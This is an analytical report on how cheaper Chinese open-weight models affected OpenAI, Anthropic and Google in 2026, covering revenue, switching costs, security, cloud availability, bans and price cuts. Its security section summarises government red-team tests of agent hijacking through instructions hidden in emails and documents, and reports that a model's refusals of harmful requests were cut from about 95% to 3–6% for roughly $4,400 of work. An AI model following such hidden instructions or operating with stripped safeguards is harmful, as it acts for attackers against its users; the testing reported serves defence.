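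Customers who need the most capable models would save less than the average suggests. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), a September report from the maker of Firefox, found that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price. Switching to it would save 40%, or less if the open model uses more tokens. The dollar estimate is also out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so the same percentages would now give a much larger sum.

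An estimate like this also assumes that customers would use the same amount of AI at the lower price. In practice, they use much more when it becomes cheaper.

### Work taken from American labs and new work

The July argument depends on whether companies would otherwise have bought the work from OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic lost revenue when the startup Lindy moved its existing traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, but it would lose none if a retailer used DeepSeek to label ten million old product photos, a job the retailer would never have paid Claude's prices for.

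The possible range is very wide. Let *d* be the fraction of Chinese models' tokens that customers would otherwise have bought from closed labs at their average price:

lost revenue ÷ actual revenue = d × s ÷ (1 − s)

On Vercel in August, *s* was 56%, so *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) was 1.27. If a tenth of the Chinese tokens replaced tokens from closed models, the closed labs lost revenue equal to 13% of what they received. If half did, the loss was 64%. These figures overstate the loss from customers who would otherwise have used a cheap American model such as GPT-5-Nano, which cost about a sixth of Vercel's average price per token in July.

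Nobody has measured *d* directly, but absolute volumes give some indication, because a lab can lose share while its sales rise. The Economist reported that in June, use of the top American labs' models on OpenRouter rose by two thirds while use of Chinese models tripled. The two groups had been about equal in May, so the American share fell from 50% to about 36%. American volume also grew over a longer period. If American models had 70% of roughly a trillion daily tokens in late 2025, they processed about 0.7 trillion a day, compared with 2.7 trillion in October 2026 even on an incomplete count.

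Vercel's figures make it possible to separate the labs. Its total token volume grew 59% between June and July, and applying each lab's share to the total gives the change in its own volume:

- Anthropic's share slipped by two points, but its volume rose by about half.
- OpenAI's volume roughly doubled, mostly through GPT-5-Nano.
- Google's volume fell by nearly 30%, as its share dropped from 24.0% to 10.7%.
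- The Chinese labs' volume nearly doubled.

Google is therefore the clearest case of a company losing usage to a Chinese model. It lost much of its personal-assistant traffic while DeepSeek's share of that work more than tripled. But almost none of the spending that Google lost went to DeepSeek. Spending on Anthropic's models, valued at list prices, rose by about 46% over the same month.

Vercel describes demand for Kimi K3 as "new rather than diverted" because the older Kimi models lost little volume when K3 arrived. That shows that K3 did not take its work from other Kimi models, but some of it could still have come from Claude or GPT. In the same report, three quarters of the teams with substantial traffic in both months had changed at least a tenth of their model mix, and Vercel concludes that K3 and GLM-5.2 were doing a meaningful share of the kind of work that used to go to closed labs.

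Ramp's data suggest that companies are using cheap models more for new work than to replace OpenAI or Anthropic. Of the companies that paid a model-serving platform in June, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, and the median company's total AI spending had risen 21% since May. Ramp infers that cheap models help these companies do more with AI. Companies buying AI for the first time were still choosing American suppliers. In August, Fortune called the change "at least a minor shift". Ramp's figures do not show how much each company paid each lab, so heavy users could still have been spending less on Claude than they otherwise would have.

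Rising sales at OpenAI and Anthropic don't rule out losses to Chinese models, because the labs might have grown faster without that competition. In October, Ramp customers' spending on tokens grew only 0.5% at Anthropic and 2.1% at OpenAI, according to Kharazian. When Ramp looked into a slowdown in August, it attributed little of it to Chinese models. Prices were falling, and companies were making cheaper American models such as Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.6 Terra the default for their staff. Investors feared that the American labs would lose revenue to Moonshot and DeepSeek, but some of the loss came from the labs' own lower prices and cheaper models.

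Chinese models could still hurt OpenAI and Anthropic by winning new work, such as customer service. Between June and October, customer service grew from 0.8% to 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, while engineering's share fell from its summer high to 72%. Kharazian expects customer-service teams to rely on fast, cheap models instead of the most capable ones. Few of these teams were buying much AI in the spring, so if they choose Chinese models, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose little existing revenue but would miss some of the growth they need once spending by engineers levels off.

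## What keeps companies from switching

Businesses considering a cheaper Chinese model in 2026 also had to weigh security, the work of switching, what their cloud provider offered and the threat of a ban. Some of these obstacles became much weaker between July and December.

### Data and security

The risk to a company's data depends on who runs the model. If the company calls DeepSeek's or Moonshot's own API, its prompts, which may contain source code or customer records, go to a business subject to Chinese law. If it runs downloaded weights on American machines, or pays an American host to do so, the developer receives none of this data. The weights are a file of numbers, so only the software around them can send data anywhere, and the company or its host controls that software.

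Even the leading critics in Congress accept this distinction. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. They concluded that users' data is much less likely to go straight to China if a company uses American servers, according to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) by the Indian news agency IANS. Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models on American servers. One helps answer about 80,000 messages a day from guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.

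Data protection was therefore a weak reason to avoid Chinese models, even in July, if a company used an American host. This safer option did not have to cost more, since at least one outside host sold V4-Flash for less than DeepSeek did.

#### Risks that remain on American servers

Moving a model to an American server does not change how it behaves. One danger is agent hijacking, in which an AI agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or document. In 2025, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow such instructions. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

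GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, much as a cautious company would, and gave the model a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. For each scenario, the testers chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, and none of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. They then used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. A company can't assume that Kimi or Qwen would do as well, so it has to test the model it plans to use.

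Political bias can also affect non-political work. The House committees cited independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive topic, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an article on a small news site. Few prompts for payroll software would mention such a topic, but a company that summarises news or answers the public's questions would run into the problem more often.

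The committees worry more broadly that ordinary tests may miss differences in a model's behaviour. Outsiders can't fully inspect Claude or GPT either, but customers who use those models have a contract with the developer. Airbnb and DoorDash have no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer, so they have no supplier to ask for help if a model misbehaves.

Weak safeguards against misuse matter to a company's choice of model mainly if it lets the public talk to the model. Attackers can use a weakly safeguarded model against any company, including one that has banned it internally. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software. The House committees reported that Z.ai's newest model initially refused about 95% of harmful requests, and that an estimated $4,400 of work cut this to between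 3% and 6%.

Buyers also get little timely help from official tests. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security in August that CAISI had tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then "languish[ed] internally for months". Officials were faster with Kimi K3, publishing the joint UK AISI / CAISI assessment a week after Moonshot unveiled the model. But that assessment covered K3's ability to hack, and an ordinary buyer has more need to know how well the model resists being hijacked.

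### Reputation, reviews and the work of moving

Companies that use a Chinese model safely may still not want to admit it. According to Constantin, Igor Marchal of the research firm Gartner warned that naming the model invites suspicion at best and, at worst, can damage the company's reputation and meet resistance from customers' purchasing departments. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, built Composer 2 on a Kimi model, but the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

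Reputation matters most to companies that sell to banks, defence agencies and other regulated customers. *Can a Chinese Startup Tank the OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs?* (Boolchandani, 2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said these customers would not use a Chinese model at any price. Gomez has an interest in saying so, because Cohere sells its own models to them. But this obstacle has probably grown since July, because the congressional investigation has given purchasing departments a public list of reasons to object.

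A large company that changes models also has to repeat its security assessment and rewrite its workflows, as Tencent News notes. Instructions that work well with Claude may work badly with Kimi, so the company has to rerun its tests. In a rare estimate of how long such a change takes, DoorDash told the House committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. DoorDash was describing a move away from Chinese models, but a move towards them should take similar effort.

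Switching saves money only if a company runs enough tasks. Suppose two engineers at $60 an hour spend six months moving a system from Fable 5 to K3, and K3 does the work equally well. Their time costs about $125,000. At Artificial Analysis's November averages, K3 saves $2.29 per task, so the company recovers the cost after about 54,500 tasks. At 500 tasks a day, that takes under four months. At 20 a day, it takes more than seven years, by which time both models will be obsolete. Switching costs therefore give companies with small, specialised systems much more reason to stay with Anthropic than they give heavy users, who provide most of its revenue.

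#### The hardware for Kimi K3

Most companies can't host K3 in-house. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the rent DeepSeek assumed for older chips in 2025, 64 chips cost $3,072 a day, or about $1.1 million a year, whether or not they are busy. Newer chips cost more to rent. At K3's average API cost of $0.86 per task, $3,072 would buy about 3,600 tasks a day. A company with fewer tasks would spend less by paying a host.

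Smaller models are easier for companies to run on their own servers. V4-Flash's 284 billion parameters take up 568 gigabytes even at sixteen bits each, so they fit in the 640 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Hardware is therefore an obstacle only for the largest models, and companies can avoid it if a supplier they already use will run those models for them.

### The cloud platforms

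In July, the biggest American cloud companies appeared not to support the Chinese open-weight models. Constantin cited Mandeep Singh and William Tong of Bloomberg Intelligence, who said that the three main AI platforms, Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure Foundry and Google's Vertex AI, did not support them.

That was too broad, at least for Amazon. IT168's *月之暗面Kimi借助亚马逊云科技推进全球业务发展* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, had reported on 10 July that Bedrock carried Kimi K2.5, an older Moonshot model. The platforms' lack of K3 is not surprising, since Moonshot released the model's weights only on the day Constantin's article appeared.

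The gap had begun to close by 30 July, when Microsoft's customers could use K3 through Fireworks. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) explains that Fireworks runs the model while Microsoft's platform handles purchasing, billing, user identity and governance. K3 reached Amazon's Bedrock on 18 September. *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026) reports that Amazon pays Moonshot a share of the revenue based on usage, and that Moonshot was pursuing similar agreements with other overseas clouds.

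The cloud platforms had given Anthropic an advantage unrelated to the quality of its models. A large company already has a contract, a budget and security approvals with its cloud provider, so it can start using a model there without months of purchasing work. Tencent News argues that companies often chose Claude simply because it was available in their cloud account, and cites an estimate that more than 40% of Anthropic's annualised revenue came through cloud platforms in the second quarter. K3 now has the same advantage on Bedrock. Amazon's filters for harmful content and hidden instructions also apply to Kimi models, which may shorten the security review.

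Amazon owns part of Anthropic and is one of its most important sales channels. But it also earns money when a customer chooses K3, so its interests differ from Anthropic's.

Switching to a Chinese model in the same catalogue doesn't always save much money. Tencent News compares DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which costs $0.14 per million input tokens, with Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, which costs $4, nearly 30 times as much. But K3's list price for input is $3, only a quarter less than Opus 5.5's, and K3 often needs more tokens.

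Anthropic and Amazon have weakened one of the arguments for open weights. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026), published on 2 December, announced that customers in regulated industries could run Claude in their own data centres on AI Factories, systems that Amazon installs there. A bank that wants to keep its data on its own premises no longer has to rule out Claude. The bank would still depend on Amazon and Anthropic, and the announcement is more about control of data than price.

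### The threat of a ban

A US ban on Chinese models would make the other obstacles irrelevant, and in July one looked possible. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump was threatening to block American access to the models, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions over alleged distillation. Beijing called the threats "technological bullying". A company considering a six-month migration had to account for the risk that Washington might soon force it to undo the work.

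American companies opposed restrictions. A group of start-ups objected to a ban, and on 24 July Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and others published an open letter supporting open models, according to the Associated Press report *Meet the American techies* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026). Supporting open models in general is a weaker position than defending Chinese ones. The signatories also have commercial reasons for it, since Microsoft rents out the servers that run open models, Nvidia sells the chips and Meta has released open models.

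The case for restrictions is based largely on a comparison with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. A congressional committee warned about Huawei's equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee believe that AI models could be harder to remove, because a company can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. They also expect costs to rise for companies that come to depend on the models. New licences already require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models.

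The comparison is only partly convincing. Replacing a model doesn't require physical work on radio towers, and DoorDash said it could replace most of its models almost at once. A company can also keep using weights it has already downloaded if the developer later changes the terms for newer versions. The committees' argument is stronger for products such as Composer, whose buyers may not know that they depend on a Chinese model.

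Opponents of a ban also question who would benefit. Kirsten Korosec, a journalist at TechCrunch, asked whether the aim was to help America win the AI race or to help "certain frontier labs do better than others". Her question has some force because the committees themselves reported that the highest-ranked American open-weight model was tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese models. If the US government banned the Chinese models, many customers would have to accept a weaker open model or pay more for a closed one, and OpenAI and Anthropic would be among the main beneficiaries.

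A ban would also be hard to enforce. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that export controls work only at certain points in the supply chain. The government could much more easily order Amazon to stop offering K3 than find every private copy.

Existing sanctions have had little effect on American users. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies can export to it but does not stop them from using its published models. Coinbase and Telnyx openly use these models.

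#### The inquiry into Airbnb and Cursor

The two House committees opened their investigation in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere and added DoorDash in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff. The committees published their 50 pages of findings on 20 November. Bot Mutiny, which read about the first 20 pages, found no allegation in them that any of the companies had broken the law.

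The committees made 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several, including an American programme to develop open-weight models and an "AI bill of materials", which records the models a product contains. The committees also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These restrictions are much narrower than the general ban Trump had threatened in July.

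#### The law in December

Bills in Congress have also focused on the government's own use of AI. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the two main proposals as of mid-October. The table adds the committees' recommendations and a chip rule described in the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

| Measure | What it restricts | Stage |
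|---|---|---|
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies' use of Chinese models and of software built on them | Introduced in the House on 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | Defense Department use of models from ten named developers, and of models derived from them | Proposal in mid-October |
| House committees' recommendations | Use in federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk infrastructure | Published on 20 November |
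| Commerce Department rule | Chinese AI companies' remote access to advanced American chips | Issued on 16 November |

In early December, an ordinary American company can still download, run and pay for Chinese open-weight models. For companies that sell to the government, the threat of restrictions is more serious than it was in July. The Senate provision also covers models that developers derive from Chinese ones by fine-tuning, merging or distillation, so a company could not avoid it by renaming a model. If the provision becomes law, Cursor could not sell the Kimi-based versions of Composer to the Defense Department. Zhou expects the proposals to discourage use even before any passes, because defence contractors and regulated companies may avoid the risk.

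The new chip rule could also reduce competition from China by slowing work on new models, though it doesn't affect those that Chinese labs have already released. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that the labs face this rule while American developers are cracking down on distillation. If the next Kimi or GLM model falls further behind, customers will have less reason to switch, regardless of whether they can legally use it.

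### The order on foreign access to Claude

American policy also gave some customers a reason to choose Chinese models. In June, the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which kept them offline for more than two weeks, according to Chan and O'Brien. Boolchandani describes a narrower measure, in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off users outside the United States because the models were unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Neither account quotes the order or cites a published text, so it is unclear whether the order covered only foreign users or also led Anthropic to withdraw the models in the United States.

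On either account, customers lost access to a model because of a decision in Washington. A company that holds the weights itself can't lose access in the same way. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, soon after the controls began. "Restricting an American model can immediately create an opening for a Chinese competitor," said Anastasios Angelopoulos, chief executive of the model-testing company Arena.

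Nobody has measured how many customers switched for this reason. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model on its release, so it would have attracted users anyway. The concern is likely to be strongest among buyers outside the United States, because the US government might restrict the next leading model too. Amazon's new service may not reassure them, because a company that runs Claude in its own data centre still needs Anthropic's permission to use it.

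## How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google changed their prices

Three days after The Next Web published the July argument, OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by 80%. By the end of November, Anthropic was charging 20% less for its newest Fable model, OpenAI was charging the same price for its own flagship, and Google was selling a rival at half price. The third step of the argument was that the labs would have to lower their prices. They did, but it is less clear that Chinese models were the reason.

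### The main price changes

Prices in the table are in dollars per million tokens, input first and output second.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Anthropic | Opus 5, successor to Opus 4.8 | $5 / $25 | $5 / $25 |
| 30 July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| 30 July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 |
| 10 August | Anthropic | Sonnet 5 | $3 / $15 planned from September | $2 / $10 kept |
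| August | Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash, successor to 3.6 Flash | $1.50 / $7.50 | $0.75 / $3.75 until 31 December |
| 21 August | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 until 30 November |
| September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol, successor to GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 |
| September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, a new top tier | – | $10 / $50 |
| By 8 October | Anthropic | Opus 5.5, successor to Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |
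| By 8 October | Anthropic | Haiku 5.5, successor to Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | about 75% cheaper to run |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Fable 5.2, successor to Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |
| 10 November | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | $2 / $10 until 30 November, then $4 / $20 |
| November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, successor to GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |

OpenAI announced the first cuts in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) but kept its largest model, Sol, at the launch price that Willison had quoted. Sol's price fell three weeks later, in what AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) described as a promotion lasting at least until 21 November. OpenAI later extended it to the end of that month. ChatGPT subscription prices did not change, but Terra and Luna now used less of a subscriber's allowance.

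Anthropic cut prices by releasing new models. In early October, Anthropic's *Pricing* still listed Opus 5 at $5 and $25, and the much older Opus 4.1 at $15 and $75, so customers had to change models to pay less. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic instead made the introductory price permanent, cancelling a 50% increase planned for 1 September. The Haiku 5.5 figure, from Tencent News, is the cost of running the model, not its list price.

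Google discounted Carbon through a rebate that returned half of customers' net spending as credits, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The same page lists a doubling of the price of Google's Flash models on 1 January 2027. *Just Three Weeks After Its Predecessor*, published by it-daily, had reported that date when Gemini 3.7 Flash came out.

These price lists don't include free usage. The gifts to Pylon, a customer-support company, included months of unlimited use, and its chief executive estimated their total value at almost $1.7 million. Constantin quotes him as saying, "There's zero loyalty that I'm seeing." If other customers got similar offers, effective prices were falling before the first list price did, but one company's estimate is weak evidence about the whole market.

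#### Cached tokens

The steepest price cuts on the top models were for cached input, the repeated text that makes up most of what an agent reads. Anthropic charged $1.00 per million cached tokens for Fable 5, $0.25 for Fable 5.1 and $0.20 for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.1's other prices were the same as Fable 5's. Anthropic also cut the cached price of Opus from $0.50 to $0.20 with Opus 5.5, and OpenAI cut Astra's from $1.00 to $0.40 between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2.

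The coding job used earlier as an example has 40,000 fresh input tokens, 400,000 cached tokens and 10,000 output tokens. One attempt cost:

- on Fable 5, $0.40 + $0.40 + $0.50 = $1.30
- on Fable 5.1, $0.40 + $0.10 + $0.50 = $1.00
- on Fable 5.2, $0.32 + $0.08 + $0.40 = $0.80

The bill fell by 38%, almost twice the 20% in the headlines. More than half of the saving came before Anthropic changed the input and output prices. These figures exclude the fee for storing text in the cache.

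### Cutting a flagship's price or adding a cheaper model

A lab that cuts the price of its best model earns less on every token it already sells. If it adds a cheaper model instead, it loses revenue only on the work that customers move to that model. Suppose a lab sells 100 million output tokens at $50 per million, for $5,000. A 20% price cut reduces that to $4,000. If the lab instead adds a second model at $25 per million and customers move 20% of their tokens to it, revenue falls only to $4,500. Adding the second model loses more revenue than the price cut once customers move more than 40% of their tokens, which is likely if the cheaper model is nearly as good.

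Anthropic first offered a cheaper model instead of cutting the price of an existing one. Constantin wrote that it had released "a powerful lower-cost model" on the Friday before his article, which was almost certainly Opus 5. Opus 5 cost the same as Opus 4.8, but The Decoder found that it approached Fable 5's performance at half the token price ($25 per million output tokens instead of $50). An Anthropic executive described the choice within the company's own range as one between intelligence and price. Fable 5.2, in November, was the first Fable model with lower input and output prices than its predecessor.

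In September, OpenAI halved the price of its Sol tier and added a more expensive model, Astra, above it. Tencent News describes GPT-6 as half price, which is true of Sol but not of the whole family. Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so the output price of OpenAI's most expensive general model rose from $30 to $50 (or from $20, counting Sol's promotion). According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model was for "the most demanding work".

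The labs also introduced more expensive options. Fable 5.2 costs $16 and $80 in a fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly. OpenAI charges $20 and $100 for GPT-6 Cyber, a version for approved security customers. These options let a lab charge more to customers who need speed or special access while competing on price for ordinary work.

### List prices going into December

The next table shows OpenAI's prices from *Flagship models*, its late-November price list, alongside Anthropic's and Google's. The last column shows what the example job would cost with each model, assuming that every model uses the same number of tokens. The prices for the three Chinese models are older: Kimi K3's are from July, GLM-5.2's are from late August, when Liu reported them, and V4-Pro's are from early September.

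| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $0.88 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $0.80 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $0.44 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $0.39 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $0.15 | $15.00 | $0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $0.26 |
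| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.22 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $0.05 | $5.00 | $0.11 |
| GLM-5.2 | – | – | $4.40 | – |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | – | – | $1.98 off-peak, $3.96 peak | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.01 |

K3 has lost most of its price advantage. In July the example job cost $0.65 on Opus 4.8, two thirds more than on K3. On Opus 5.5 it costs 13% more than on K3, but K3 tends to use more tokens, which could easily make it the more expensive of the two. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon are cheaper than K3 for the same number of tokens.

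DeepSeek no longer has the lowest prices. The job costs 1.3 cents on GPT-6 Luna and would have cost 2.8 cents on DeepSeek's V4-Pro even at its July discount. Fable's output price is now about 20 times V4-Pro's off-peak price and 10 times its peak price, down from 57 times in July. DeepSeek's price increases narrowed the gap more than Anthropic's cut did.

### What businesses paid

Ramp tracks an effective price that, unlike list prices, reflects which models customers choose. It is essentially what American businesses on Ramp's platform spend on tokens divided by the number of tokens they use. It fell 41%, from a 2026 peak of $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in early September. The September figure is lower than the uncached input price of every Claude model on Anthropic's October list, so a large share of the tokens must have been cached input or come from cheaper suppliers.

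The effective price can fall because a lab cuts its rates or offers a discount, because customers move to smaller models, or because their agents reread more cached text. It is a good measure of average revenue per token, but a fall doesn't by itself mean that any supplier became cheaper.

Ramp's second measure, the share of tokens that go to frontier models, isolates part of the change in customers' choices. Ramp lists the frontier models as Opus, Fable and Sol. Their share fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September as companies changed their default models. Kharazian called the trend a "crack in the AI thesis" in an interview with Fortune (2026).

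The drop in flagship models' share of tokens explains little of the 41% fall in the average price. Even if all other tokens had been free, a drop from 53% to 45% would have lowered the average price by only 15%. If flagship tokens cost five times as much as the rest, the reduction would have been about 10%. The price also began falling in March, while the flagship share didn't begin falling until August and was still higher in September than at the start of July. Lower rates, more caching and changes within each group of models must account for most of the fall in price.

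Other trackers also show prices falling, but they don't confirm the exact level. Park reported in *Three Labs Cut Frontier Prices in 72 Hours* that an index from the company Silicon Data stood at $0.97 per million tokens on 1 September. The data firm YipitData found that effective prices fell 39% between July and December 2025 but only 6% in early 2026, when large cloud customers were sending more of their tokens to high-end models. The fall that Ramp recorded by September was about as large as the one YipitData found in the second half of 2025, long before Kimi K3.

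### Whether Chinese competition caused the cuts

Prices would have fallen in 2026 without any new pressure from China. In September, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year, or 19% a month at a steady pace. The 20% cuts for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 each equal about a month of this decline, and both models were also better than their predecessors. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the ability, including 40-fold for matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions.

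But the trend partly reflects Chinese competition, including DeepSeek's price cuts, so the two can't be weighed against each other as separate causes. Epoch AI in effect measured the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score, and in 2026 that model was often Chinese. The estimate shows that prices were already falling before July, but not how fast they would have fallen if only American companies had been selling models.

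#### The companies' explanations

OpenAI attributed its July cuts to efficiency and did not mention China. It said Sol had helped engineers rewrite low-level software, reducing the cost of serving the model by 20%, and that Sol's experiments had made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If the two gains compound, cost falls by about 30%. That would be enough for Terra's 20% cut, but Luna's 80% cut would require either much larger gains or a high profit margin at the launch price. OpenAI also said the new prices reflected years of improvements, and that Luna matched the leading models of a year earlier for about 6% as much per task. That is a 17-fold fall in a year, close to Epoch AI's average.

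Anthropic gave no reason for keeping Sonnet 5's price down and did not respond to questions from the technology site The Stack. Companies preparing an IPO have good reason not to say that cheaper rivals are forcing them to cut prices, so their silence about China is only weak evidence that Chinese models did not affect their pricing.

Journalists were more willing to name China. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that this cut came three weeks after launch, while price cuts often take months. It also said that Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on both labs to justify their costs. Liu credits China outright in the headline. The Decoder saw Opus 5 as a response to both GPT-5.6 Sol and Chinese competitors. None of them cites an internal document or a named executive saying that a Chinese price led to a particular cut.

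#### The cheapest models

Luna's price cut is the best evidence that Chinese models influenced American prices. OpenAI released Luna about a week before Moonshot unveiled K3, and cut its price by 80% two weeks after the unveiling. In Artificial Analysis's July tests, Luna was already the cheapest model at its level, at 21 cents per task. Only DeepSeek's lower-scoring V4-Pro was far cheaper, at 4 cents. The cut brings Luna to about 4 cents too, if it uses the same number of tokens. OpenAI didn't need to go that low to beat its American rivals on price.

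The cancellation of Sonnet 5's price increase is harder to attribute to one competitor, because either K3 or GPT-5.6 Terra was reason enough for it. At $3 and $15, Sonnet 5 would have cost the same as K3, which many customers were then trying for the first time, and more than GPT-5.6 Terra, whose price OpenAI had cut 11 days before.

By autumn, American companies were also undercutting one another at this end of the market. 정 reports that Microsoft released MAI Code 2 Flash, which performs similarly to Haiku 5.5 on coding and costs about a fifth as much.

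#### The flagships

Competition among American companies explains the later cuts better than Chinese competition does. OpenAI released GPT-6 in September and soon overtook Anthropic in developers' spending on OpenRouter. Anthropic then released Opus 5.5 at a price 20% below that of Opus 5. Tencent News, which had good reason to emphasise the Chinese models, wrote that OpenAI was pushing down the price of Claude while Chinese models lowered what the whole market expected to pay.

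Fable's case is similar. After GPT-6 Astra came out, it took 13% of business AI spending in Ramp's data, compared with 8% for Fable, 정 reports. Anthropic was therefore losing ground at the top of the market to an American model with the same list prices for input and output, not to a cheap Chinese one. Google had also announced Carbon nearly two weeks before its general release on 10 November (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*), so Anthropic knew that another strong competitor was coming when it priced Fable 5.2. Google released Carbon to the public at a quarter of Fable 5.2's price, one day after Anthropic cut Fable's price.

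The labs' prices also match too closely to be a coincidence. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 and $50, and their successors both cost $8 and $40. Opus 5.5, Carbon and the discounted GPT-5.6 Sol all cost $4 and $20. Moonshot's K3 fits the same pattern at $3 and $15, which is what Anthropic charged for earlier Sonnet models. DeepSeek's and Z.ai's prices are well outside the pattern.

Rivalry between the American labs also began before K3. In June Anthropic dropped a plan to give subscribers a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200 for agent software and charge them by the token once they had used it up. The Decoder attributed the decision partly to a looming price war with OpenAI. K3's arrival did not immediately weaken Anthropic's pricing. In July the average Anthropic token on Vercel's gateway cost 4.4 times as much as the average token from all other labs, up from 3.4 times in June.

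#### Competition without switching

Ramp concluded that open-source and Chinese models were not driving the trends in its data, because so few businesses used the platforms that offer them. This is strong evidence against the idea that the average price fell because customers moved to DeepSeek. It is weaker evidence about why the labs cut their prices, since a lab may cut prices to keep customers from leaving, and if it succeeds, few leave. A customer can also use a Chinese model's price to bargain without ever running the model.

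That indirect pressure probably mattered most for the cheapest models, where customers can switch with little loss of quality. Luna's 80% price cut, for example, is hard to explain without competition from DeepSeek. Anthropic would probably have had to cut the prices of Opus and Fable even without the Chinese labs, because OpenAI and Google were selling comparable models for the same price or less.

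## How falling prices affect what an AI company is worth

Whatever caused the price cuts of 2026, they lower the value of OpenAI and Anthropic only if they reduce the cash that shareholders can expect. Three formulas connect price to value:

- revenue = tokens sold × effective price
- profit = revenue − serving cost − research and training − other costs
- value = cash in year 1 ÷ (1 + r) + cash in year 2 ÷ (1 + r)² + cash in year 3 ÷ (1 + r)³, and so on

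Here r is the yearly return investors want. At 10%, $100 received in a year is worth about $91 today, and $100 received in ten years about $39. Most of the profit the two labs' investors hope for is years away, so the valuations depend mainly on future prices and costs.

### How many more tokens a lab must sell

Ramp's effective price for American businesses fell 41% between March and early September. After a fall of that size, a lab has to sell 1 ÷ 0.59, or about 1.7 times, as many tokens to keep its revenue level. Keeping its profit level takes more if each token still costs the same to serve:

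tokens needed, as a multiple of the old number = m ÷ (m − f)

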